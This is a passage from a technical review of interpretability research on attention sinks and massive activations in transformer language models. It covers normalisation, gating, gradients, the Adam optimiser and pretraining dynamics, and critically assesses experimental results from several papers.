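A head computes the sink token's key by multiplying this vector by a matrix, so the key is close to a fixed combination of two rows of that matrix, whatever the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that sink keys typically span only one or two dimensions. The queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink key than to other keys in heads with a sink, but not in heads without one.

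This works only if the large values are in a few channels. If every channel were 100 times larger, RMSNorm would divide the factor out. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that fits this reasoning. Scaling up an arbitrary token's hidden state did not create an attention sink there, but preventing the token from attending to earlier ones did.

The value vector is nearly constant for the same reason as the key. Sun and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution to the attention output from that of all the other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the sink tokens' contribution was nearly identical wherever in the text they measured it, and very similar across four other prompts in each of the three layers they compared. They concluded that the model uses massive activations to add a constant bias to the attention output.

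### Giving each head its own sink

If massive activations exist to supply this bias, a model that already has one should not develop them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training three versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps. In one version, every head had an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belonged to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\, k']}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

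Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_h$ is the dimension of each of these vectors. This version developed no massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer. The standard GPT-2 did develop them, as did a version with a learned sink token in front of every training sequence. All three performed equally well. The paper gives their perplexity as 3.04, but this is almost certainly the loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21.

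The sink token probably failed to remove massive activations because it passes through the layers like any other token. Its hidden state still has to become constant and distinctive, and with RMSNorm or LayerNorm, a few very large channels are an effective way to do that. The extra keys and values don't need such a hidden state because they go directly into each attention head.

Three other modifications also left massive activations in place:

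- an extra key and value fixed at zero, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator and lets the remaining weights sum to less than one
- an extra learned coordinate on every query and key, which changes the attention scores
- a learned constant added to the attention output, outside the softmax

The zero key gives a head a way to return almost nothing, but its failure is consistent with the argument because the key is hard to use. Its score is 0 with every query, so with 1,000 ordinary tokens it gets 90% of the attention only when all the others score about −9. A learned key can score highly with some queries and poorly with others, so a head can use it much more easily.

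Gu and colleagues separated the role of the key from that of the value. They trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if a position received more than 30% of its attention on average in sequences of 64 tokens.

| Added to the model | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
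|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 | Yes, on the sink token |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 | No |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 | Yes |

Adding a learned key to attention is enough to remove massive activations, even if the key's value is zero, but adding only a learned value does not remove them. I think this is an important correction to the original account. Attention needs somewhere to put unused weight, but it doesn't seem to need the constant vector that this weight adds to the output.

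An extra key rarely serves as an attention sink when its value is a large constant vector. When Gu and colleagues fixed the value at a large vector instead of zero, the share of heads with a sink on the extra key fell from 73.34% to 1.51%. Sinks returned to the first token in 25.88% of heads, and massive activations also returned.

### Attention weights that need not add up to one

If the argument is right, sinks should also disappear when the attention weights can all be small. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns each score $s$ into a weight independently of the others. If no token is relevant to a head, all its weights can then be close to zero.

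Only 0.44% of heads in the sigmoid model had a sink, and the model had no massive activations. Its validation loss was 3.70, slightly better than the 3.73 with softmax. (To measure sinks on the same scale, the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to one, but only for the measurement.)

A sigmoid differs from softmax in other ways, so this comparison alone wouldn't show that dividing the weights by their sum is responsible for the sinks. A further run does show this, because it changed only the division. When the model divided its sigmoid weights by their sum during training, 30.24% of heads had a sink.

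The result held in models with 1 billion parameters. Sinks appeared in 45.11% of heads with softmax and 2.46% with the unnormalised sigmoid, and the sigmoid model again had no massive activations. Its loss was slightly worse this time, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax. It remains unclear whether a much larger model could drop the constraint with such a small increase in loss.

### Over-mixing

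Barbero and colleagues argue that heads often do nothing because too much attention is harmful. Each head averages the value vectors of several tokens, and repeating this over many layers makes the hidden states of different tokens more similar, which they call over-mixing. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or nonlinear functions, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Real transformers have both, so the problem is less severe.

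They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers, and derive the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

where $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the total attention weight, over all heads, on one step of the path, plus a term for the residual connection. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the sink has only 10% left for everything else, so the paths between ordinary tokens become weaker at every layer.

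More layers, heads and tokens create more paths, so larger models and longer contexts should produce stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model give the BOS token more than 80% of their attention, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths.

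Their direct test of mixing is less convincing. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further without the BOS token. But removing that token can damage a model in many ways at once, and the Gemma result may partly reflect that damage. In their own small models trained with BOS always in first position, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

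The need to limit over-mixing explains why sinks are useful, but not what massive activations add. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink token. The RMSNorm calculation above makes this plausible, since a sink token with massive activations passes on almost no information about its own word.

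The paper also reports that, with massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector brought the attention sinks back. This agrees with the result from small models, where a learned key with a value of zero was sufficient. One function of massive activations may therefore be to make the sink token harmless to attend to, and there are other ways to do this.

### Attention sinks without massive activations

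*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* makes the strongest case that attention does not need massive activations. It argues that massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together because of the architecture, and that either can exist without the other. The ICML version is titled *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, so the two versions are not independent evidence.

The paper's evidence comes from Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch with one change at a time. The baseline was trained on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio below is the share of heads in which a position in the first half of a 64-token sequence receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

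| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm, input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of 32 dimensions instead of 128 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Heads of 8 dimensions | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
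| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

An extra RMSNorm on each block's output limits how much a single block can add to the residual stream. With this change, the largest activation fell by 86%, but the sink ratio barely changed and perplexity did not get worse.

DynamicTanh is even more informative because it squashes each channel separately, so a huge value in one channel can't push the others towards zero. If massive activations exist because of that effect, a model with DynamicTanh doesn't need them, and its largest activation was only 153. Yet it had more sinks than the baseline, still at the first token. The first token is the only one with no preceding context, so the model can evidently distinguish it in other ways.

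Whether these models have lost their massive activations depends on the definition. The value of 92 is below the usual threshold of 100, but 153 and 520 are above it, and the paper gives no medians to compare them with. It also reports only one figure per setting and doesn't show how much that figure would vary between runs, so I wouldn't read much into the small differences in perplexity. The drop from 3,818 to 92, with nearly the same sink ratio, is much less likely to be due to chance.

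The sink ratio and the largest activation both fall in the rows for smaller heads. The paper attributes this to a head with few dimensions having little room to separate the sink key from the other keys. Smaller heads also make the model worse, but the pattern is similar when the total size of all heads stays the same. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, the sink ratio was 11.0% and the largest activation was 1,205.

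This is compatible with the normalisation results. If a pre-norm model develops massive activations partly because they help it form sinks, then making sinks harder to form should reduce both the sinks and the massive activations. If the model can form sinks another way, making massive activations harder to develop should reduce only the activations.

When the researchers fed the model whole sequences but left the first 1,023 positions out of the loss, sinks became much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. If massive activations existed only to create sinks, they should have shrunk. Something else must also influence their size, perhaps the effects on gradients that other researchers have proposed.

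The paper concludes from this experiment that sinks mainly support short-range prediction, by letting some heads ignore distant tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the over-mixing explanation, since over-mixing should be worst in long contexts. However, the researchers measured the sink ratio on 64-token sequences, and this model's training loss excluded all positions that early. The model may still form sinks at the later positions it was trained to predict from. Measuring the ratio on long sequences would show whether it does.

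The maximum context length made little difference here. The sink ratio was 42.1% with up to 256 tokens, 46.3% with 1,024 and 46.0% with 4,096. Barbero and colleagues found a much larger difference, but their range started at 128 tokens, and their models were far smaller. Both results could be right if the effect of longer contexts levels off early.

Massive activations can also occur without sinks in ordinary pretrained models. Gu and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B a sequence of one repeated token. Attention then averages identical value vectors, which changes nothing, so every position has the same hidden state as the first, including its massive activations. The share of heads with a sink on the first token dropped from 92.47% on natural text to zero, because a massive activation helps to create a sink only if other tokens lack it.

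These experiments don't show that a model can do without massive activations once it has them. During pretraining, the attention heads of LLaMA2-7B learned to rely on a key that comes from two channels with huge activations, and the model's performance collapses when those channels are set to zero. A model trained with DynamicTanh never develops that dependence.

### Gated attention

A gate gives a head an explicit way to do nothing. In *gated attention*, which Zihan Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model multiplies the attention output by a learned factor that can be close to zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compared several kinds of gate in its 7-billion-parameter models:

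| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Computed from the hidden state, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Computed from the hidden state, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Computed from the hidden state, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Learned constant, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Computed from the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

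The gates that removed nearly all sinks depend on the current hidden state and control each head or channel separately. A constant gate can't switch a head off for one token and on for the next, and a single gate per token, shared by all heads, can't switch off one head while leaving another on. With the shared gate, almost a third of heads still had a sink, but the largest activation was only 316, so this is another case where sinks remained even though the massive activations were much smaller.

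Peng and colleagues found the same effect on sinks in models with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. Compared with a baseline enlarged to about the same number of parameters, gated attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 54.11% to 0.51% and raised mean accuracy on six tasks from 52.26% to 54.55%. The gain from gating shrank when they trained on five times as much data.

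Force-sink Masking, a method from the same paper, takes the opposite approach and makes a sink easier to form. It reserves a few channels for the first token. At every layer, it sets the first token's other channels to zero and sets the reserved channels to zero at every other token. This gives the first token a distinctive state without large values. The share of heads with sinks rose to 71.27%, and accuracy was 54.60%. According to the paper, the method also suppressed unusually large values in the hidden state more effectively than the alternatives, including gated attention.

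This is close to a direct test of the claim that massive activations give the sink token its special state. That state helps form a sink, but massive activations are only one way to produce it.

Peng and colleagues' results don't support their further suggestion that more sinks consistently mean better performance. Gated attention had almost no sinks but performed about as well as Force-sink Masking. A baseline with sinks in 33.24% of heads also had a higher mean accuracy (54.03%) than one with sinks in 67.97% (53.38%), though the two had different learning rates.

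One disagreement about gates remains unresolved. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, gating can remove massive activations while largely preserving attention sinks. That describes the model with one gate per token quite well, but not the models with a gate per head or channel, or the gated models that Peng and colleagues trained. The papers may disagree because they refer to different kinds of gate.

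## What gradients, normalisation and the optimiser contribute

A sink token can stand out without values in the thousands. Suppose the other channels of LLaMA2-7B's first token each have a magnitude of 0.2. Their squares add up to about 164, so a single value of 130 would make up 99% of the vector's squared length, and RMSNorm would shrink the other channels to almost nothing. The largest massive activation is 2,622, about twenty times as large as 130, but the extra size hardly changes what later blocks receive because RMSNorm divides it out.

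*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) argues that attention sinks concentrate gradients on one token, and that a very large hidden state weakens those gradients before they reach earlier layers.

### Gradients collect at the sink token

Training adjusts the weights using the *gradient*, which measures how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule, working back from the loss to the first layer. A hidden state $x$ also has a gradient, $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, with one entry per channel. Earlier layers receive the training signal from a token through this vector.

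Attention sends gradients backwards along the same weights it uses to send values forwards. If a head's output at token $t$ is $y_t = \sum_{j \le t} p_{tj} v_j$, the gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} p_{ts}\, \nabla_{y_t} \mathcal{L}$$

A later token that gives the sink 60% of its attention therefore sends 60% of its gradient back to the sink's value vector. If every token in a 2,048-token text did so, the sink would receive a total attention weight of about 1,229, and the other tokens would receive an average of 0.4 each. The size of the sink's gradient depends on how similar the later tokens' gradients are. If they were identical, the gradient of the sink's value vector would be 1,229 times as large as a single later token's full gradient. If they were unrelated, they would mostly cancel, and the sink's gradient would be only about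 27 times as large. Chen, Lin and Yao prove a general version of this, assuming that the later tokens' gradients share an average.

They call the concentration a *gradient sink* and measure it as the size of the first token's gradient divided by the average for the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, in models they trained and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. The figures for those four released models come from running the finished weights on new text, not from their original training.

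Most of the excess comes through the value vectors, and some through the keys. None comes through the first token's query, which has a gradient of exactly zero because that token can attend only to itself.

### Why a large state shrinks the gradient

The gradient passes through RMSNorm on its way back to the hidden state. Write $r$ for $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, so that the output is $y_i = g_i x_i / r$. Changing $x_j$ changes the numerator of $y_j$, and it also changes $r$, which all channels share. Since $r^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2$, the derivative of $r$ is $x_j/(dr)$, and the quotient rule gives

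$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{g_i}{r}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{x_i x_j}{d r^2}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Because $d r^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2$, the chain rule turns this into

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)\big(g \odot \nabla_y \mathcal{L}\big)$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a vector that lies along $x$, so it can't make the vector longer. Multiplying by the gains $g$ lengthens a vector by at most the largest gain. Therefore

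$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert \le \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, \lVert \nabla_y \mathcal{L} \rVert$$

The first token of LLaMA2-7B has an RMS of about 48. For a token with an RMS of 0.5 and the same incoming gradient, the limit would be 96 times higher. A large enough hidden state can therefore offset a gradient sink as large as the one Chen, Lin and Yao measured.

Their measurements fit this explanation. At the first token, the gradient grows sharply as it passes back through the attention block, and RMSNorm then shrinks it by a similar amount. In most layers, the total after adding the residual connection's gradient is about the same size as before. The feed-forward block amplifies the first token's gradient much less, so attention seems to be the source. Qwen3-8B fits less well than the other released models. The paper suggests that post-training may be the reason but doesn't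 test this.

However, the bound describes the effect of a large hidden state but does not explain how the weights come to produce one. The matrix in brackets removes any gradient along $x$, because a longer $x$ gives the same output, so this path never pushes the hidden state directly towards a larger size. Training also does not aim for a smaller gradient, since it minimises the loss, not the size of the gradient.

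### Weakening the gradient in another way

If massive activations are a response to gradient sinks, they should shrink when something else weakens the gradient. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with *V-scale*, which rescales each value vector before the head averages them:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}\, v$$

Each head learns its own $C$, which starts near the typical squared length of a value vector. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is a tenth of $C$, the gradient falls to 26% of its original size along $v$ and to 9% in directions perpendicular to $v$. If $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is ten times $C$, the gradient hardly changes.

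In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the median gradient-sink ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's hidden state shrank clearly, and so did the output of its feed-forward blocks, which V-scale does not alter directly. A 1-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and its WikiText perplexity was 22.83, compared with 22.84 for the baseline.

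V-scale also shrinks the sink's values in the forward pass, which could by itself have reduced the massive activations. To rule this out, the researchers trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that used the original value vectors in the forward pass and the derivative of V-scale only in the backward pass. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and it kept substantial attention sinks.

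This control is the best evidence for the gradient account. A given set of weights computes exactly the same outputs with or without the altered derivative, so any need for a distinctive sink token remains, yet the activations became smaller. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the altered derivative weakens the gradient of every short value vector, not just the sink's, and the paper doesn't exclude effects of the data, the optimiser or numerical precision. The activations also only shrank, and a smaller state could still be large enough to stand out after RMSNorm, as the value of 130 in LLaMA2-7B would be.

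An 8-bit test links the result to the spike layer. When the researchers used one fixed range per activation tensor, perplexity rose to 33.55 in the 1-billion-parameter baseline but only to 25.46 with V-scale. Applying this only to the feed-forward matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ gave almost the same gap, 32.94 compared with 25.21. The input to that matrix is the intermediate state, where Oh and colleagues saw the extreme values first appear in Llama-3-8B.

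Most of the earlier experiments on attention don't favour either account. An extra learned key removes massive activations, but it also lets gradients from later tokens flow into the key instead of a hidden state. A model in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that normalised only the input to queries and keys also fits both accounts. Its largest activation was 92, but its value vectors came from the unnormalised hidden state, so a large state would no longer have weakened the gradient flowing back through them.

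The model from that paper whose loss left out the first 1,023 of 4,096 positions fits neither account well. If the loss is an average over positions, leaving those out raises the weight of each remaining position by only a third, which seems too small a change in the gradients to explain the tenfold growth of the largest activation.

### The token's overall scale

The bound depends on the RMS of the whole hidden state, so it shouldn't matter which channel makes that RMS large. McClendon and colleagues tested this in their 51-million-parameter model. They removed one large channel at a time by zeroing the weights that write to it in every layer. Without further training, they ran the model forwards and backwards once and multiplied the sink token's gradient norm by the RMS of its hidden state.

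If the gradient is proportional to 1/RMS, the product of the gradient and the RMS should stay the same when a channel is removed. The product was 0.94 after removing the largest channel, and between 0.89 and 0.95 after removing each of six other large channels instead. The largest channel therefore has no special effect on the gradient.

The test is weaker evidence for the 1/RMS relationship itself. Removing the largest channel changed the RMS by only about 5%, and the product varied by about 7% across the other channels, so a gradient that didn't depend on the RMS could have given similar numbers. A model with a more isolated pair of massive activations would test the relationship more strictly. In LLaMA2-7B, removing the value of 2,622 and leaving 1,547 would cut the RMS from 48 to 24, so the gradient should roughly double.

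Another experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence for the role of overall scale. The researchers doubled the largest channel in one copy of the model. In another, they enlarged the top 16 channels together until the RMS rose by the same amount. After 300 more training steps, the first copy had lost 73% of the excess RMS and the second 71%, even though the first change distorted the direction of the hidden state eleven times as much.

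In the experiment, a hidden state that is too large also shrinks again. The bound doesn't explain this, because it gives only the minimum size that keeps the gradient below a chosen level, and any larger size would work as well. It also doesn't specify which level training requires, so it can't predict how large the activations become. The activations peak and then decline, and McClendon and colleagues trace the peak to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training.

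### Why the values sit in single channels

Attention and the gradient bound require only a long vector in a fixed direction, so neither explains why the large values are concentrated in one or two channels. The first token's hidden state in LLaMA2-7B has a length of about 3,044. If that length were spread evenly over the 4,096 channels, each value would have a magnitude of about 48, and none would be above 100. The RMS would be the same, and RMSNorm could still produce nearly the same vector in every text.

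*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why the architecture gives no reason to prefer single channels. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation $R$, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$, the hidden state $h$ becomes $Rh$. Each reading matrix undoes the rotation, since $W R^\top R h = W h$. The model therefore computes the same function with its large values in different places, so something must break this symmetry during training for single channels to be preferred.

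They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels, and counted any value above 6 as an outlier. A typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 channels. They also measured *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for normally distributed numbers and about $d$ for a vector of $d$ entries with only one nonzero. The kurtosis of the model's hidden states was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the states.

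LayerNorm was one suspected cause of the outliers, because it subtracts the mean and gives each channel its own gain, and neither operation commutes with rotation. The researchers replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all channels. The model trained equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Numerical precision was another possible explanation. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small values in separate channels might help. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss. The researchers then trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. One used the same rotation wherever a block read from or wrote to the residual stream, and the other used a different one at each of those points. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly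 3.

With the shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared once the model rotated the hidden state back for a block to use. They follow the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, not those in which it adds up the residual stream. With different rotations, only slight traces remained, mostly in early layers. Large outliers apparently develop only if the blocks share a coordinate system.

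The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimiser used for most language models. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and of its square, $u$, and updates the weight by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{u} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The division gives weights with small but steady gradients nearly the same step as weights with large ones. For example, if two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1, both move by about $\eta$, so the step points halfway between the two axes. Rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, and the same gradient has components of 7.1 and 7.0. Adam again takes equal steps along both axes, but this time the combined step lies along the original first axis. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

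### Training without Adam

Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam by ruling out other causes, and they called the conclusion provisional. They didn't train a model with another optimiser. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which treats all directions alike. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero without it. The run without Adam took about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so the difference isn't due to a poorer model.

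The comparison isolates the optimiser's effect well, but in a very small model. It does not explain how Adam's scaling concentrates large values in single channels, which Caples and Neuhaus list as a question for further work.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the idea at a much larger scale. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens using Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling each weight's update separately. They also used an RMSNorm with a single gain and added a learned projection that redistributes large values from the embeddings.

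Park and colleagues report an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for their model, compared with as much as 1,818.56 in standard models. With weights and activations compressed to 4 bits, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The method added about 2% overhead to training.

Outliers of this kind can therefore be avoided in a model of useful size. The result is a less clean test of the Adam explanation, because three things changed at once. The single-gain RMSNorm is probably not enough to prevent outliers on its own, since Elhage and colleagues found them with it, but the embedding projection could account for part of the effect.

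Kurtosis also can't show whether the sink token still has the unusually large hidden state that the gradient account requires, because it measures how unevenly values are distributed and ignores their overall scale. An excess kurtosis near zero rules out large values in a few channels, but the vector can still be long. If LLaMA2-7B's first-token vector had the same length spread over all 4,096 channels like random noise, it would have an excess kurtosis near zero and an RMS of 48.

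### Splitting the residual stream

Another possible explanation is that the residual stream has two conflicting roles. It is a workspace that every block can change, and it also carries the result the model uses to predict the next token. Massive activations might be a way to keep something stable in a stream that constantly changes. Vemula (2026) tested this in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* by giving each role its own stream.

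Blocks can write to the workspace stream $D$ and erase from it. The answer stream $C$ only accumulates:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. By the end of training, the model predicts from $C$ alone. If the conflict between the two roles caused massive activations, $C$ should not contain them.

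Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters. The table shows the larger ones, whose perplexities were all between 55.4 and 57.7. The outlier ratio is the largest channel's average magnitude over all tokens, divided by the median channel's. First-token concentration is that channel's magnitude at the first token, divided by its average magnitude over all tokens.

| Stream | Outlier ratio | First-token concentration |
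|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Workspace stream $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Answer stream $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Answer stream $C$, stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The answer stream still had an outlier, which was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. Making the penalty on writes to $C$ six times as strong concentrated the outlier further. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations wherever they read out their answer, which suggests that the activations have a function.

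The data support a more modest conclusion. Separating the two roles doesn't remove the outliers, which counts against the conflict between the roles as their main cause, but the experiment doesn't identify the function the outliers serve. In the standard model, the outlier was about as large at other tokens as at the first, so it looks more like an outlier feature than a massive activation. The outliers in $C$ and $D$ are both in channel 22, and since $C$ consists of copies of $D$ passed through $P$, the model may have carried the outlier over from $D$. The workspace stream still fed ordinary softmax attention through RMSNorm, so both the attention and gradient accounts would predict large values there.

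### Which explanations compete

These studies measured different things, which limits how directly their results bear on one another:

| Study | Quantity measured | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Lin and Yao | Length of the first token's hidden state | The token's overall scale |
| McClendon and colleagues | Largest channels and RMS at the sink token | Massive activations, on the relaxed definition, and overall scale |
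| Elhage and colleagues | Values above 6 and kurtosis, over many tokens | Mostly outlier features |
| Caples and Neuhaus | Excess kurtosis | Concentration in single channels |
| Park and colleagues | Excess kurtosis | Concentration in single channels |
| Vemula | Channel averages over all tokens | Outlier features, and their concentration on the first token |

The attention and gradient accounts are competing explanations for the large size of the sink token's hidden state, but both can be partly right. Attention may favour a state that stands out after RMSNorm, which requires values of perhaps a hundred in LLaMA2-7B, while gradients may account for much of the remaining size. The backward-only version of V-scale supports this division, though only in a small model.

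Adam's role is compatible with both of the other explanations. It explains why a large vector lies along one or two channels instead of spreading over thousands, while any of the proposed reasons could explain why a model needs such a vector. The evidence for Adam's role comes mainly from outlier features and kurtosis, so applying it to massive activations is an inference, but a reasonable one, since the rotation argument applies to any large vector in the residual stream.

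The attention and gradient accounts also differ on the order of events. Gradients can't collect at a token until later tokens attend to it, so under the gradient account, the attention sink should form first and the massive activation should grow in response. If massive activations help create the sink, they should grow before it or alongside it. Researchers can test the order using checkpoints saved during pretraining.

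## When they appear in pretraining, and what fixes their channel and size

Massive activations are absent when training starts, as Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found by comparing Pythia's first and last checkpoints. Pythia is also well suited to studying what happens between those checkpoints, because EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each model, one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000 and extra ones within the first 512 steps.

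### The shape of the rise

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured at least 37 checkpoints per model, using 10 text sequences, and recorded the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer. In some layers the ratio shoots up, peaks and falls again. In others it climbs until the end of training, quickly at first and then more slowly. One formula with five parameters fits both shapes:

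$$r(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\log x + K, \qquad x = \tau t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step, and the parameters work as follows:

- $\tau$ converts training steps into the curve's own time, $x$. A larger $\tau$ makes everything happen sooner.
- $t_0$ is the value of $x$ at step 0, so it sets where on the curve training begins.
- $A$ sets the height of the rise, which comes from $\log x$.
- $\kappa$ sets how soon the exponential term pulls the ratio back down.
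- $K$ is the level at which the ratio would settle if training went on forever.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak where $\kappa\, x \log x = 1$. Suppose $x$ starts at 1 and grows by 1 every 10,000 steps. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the peak is at $x \approx 5.7$, or about step 47,000. With $\kappa = 0.01$, it is at $x \approx 29.5$, or about step 285,000. Pythia trains for only half that many steps, so the curve for the layer with $\kappa = 0.01$ would rise throughout training.

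The curve fits closely, with an average $R^2$ (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.984 over 188 layers. But a curve with five free parameters should fit a smooth series well, and some layers had only 27 data points. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried a three-parameter curve that engineers use for damped vibrations. It scored above 0.96 in six of the nine models, but only 0.63 in one of the others. The good fit is therefore evidence that massive activations develop smoothly and regularly, but weaker evidence for the exact five-parameter formula, which has no theoretical derivation yet. The paper's claim that the curve fits larger models better is doubtful, because two of its tables list the lowest score, 0.9307, for different models.

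The two shapes occur at different depths. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 to 3 and layer 16 (the last) peak early, while layers 4 to 15 rise throughout training. Across the Pythia family, the first one to three layers and the last one or two typically peak within 60,000 steps. The middle layers have much higher ratios and are mostly still rising at the end of training, especially in models with at least 410 million parameters. This division resembles the path described earlier, in which an early block writes the massive activations and a late one cancels them. The layers that peak early may be the ones before the activations are written or after they are cancelled.

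The formula predicts an eventual peak for the middle layers too, but only because the fitting procedure kept $\kappa$ positive. No Pythia checkpoint is late enough to show whether such a peak exists.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tried to predict the five parameters from a layer's position and the model's dimensions. On held-out layers, their best methods reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\kappa$, but only about 0.06 for $\tau$. The architecture therefore seems to predict the final ratio well but the timing hardly at all. Even the 0.85 may be optimistic, because the test set was a fifth of the 188 layers, and the training set probably included neighbouring layers of the same model.

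The number of attention heads relative to the number of channels predicted $K$ best. Models with fewer, larger heads tended to have higher activation ratios, which agrees with the results for 7-billion-parameter models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, where models with smaller heads had smaller massive activations.

### A rising ratio with a shrinking activation

The ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise even when the largest activation shrinks. If the largest activation falls from 40 to 36 while the median falls from 0.2 to 0.12, the ratio rises from 200 to 300.

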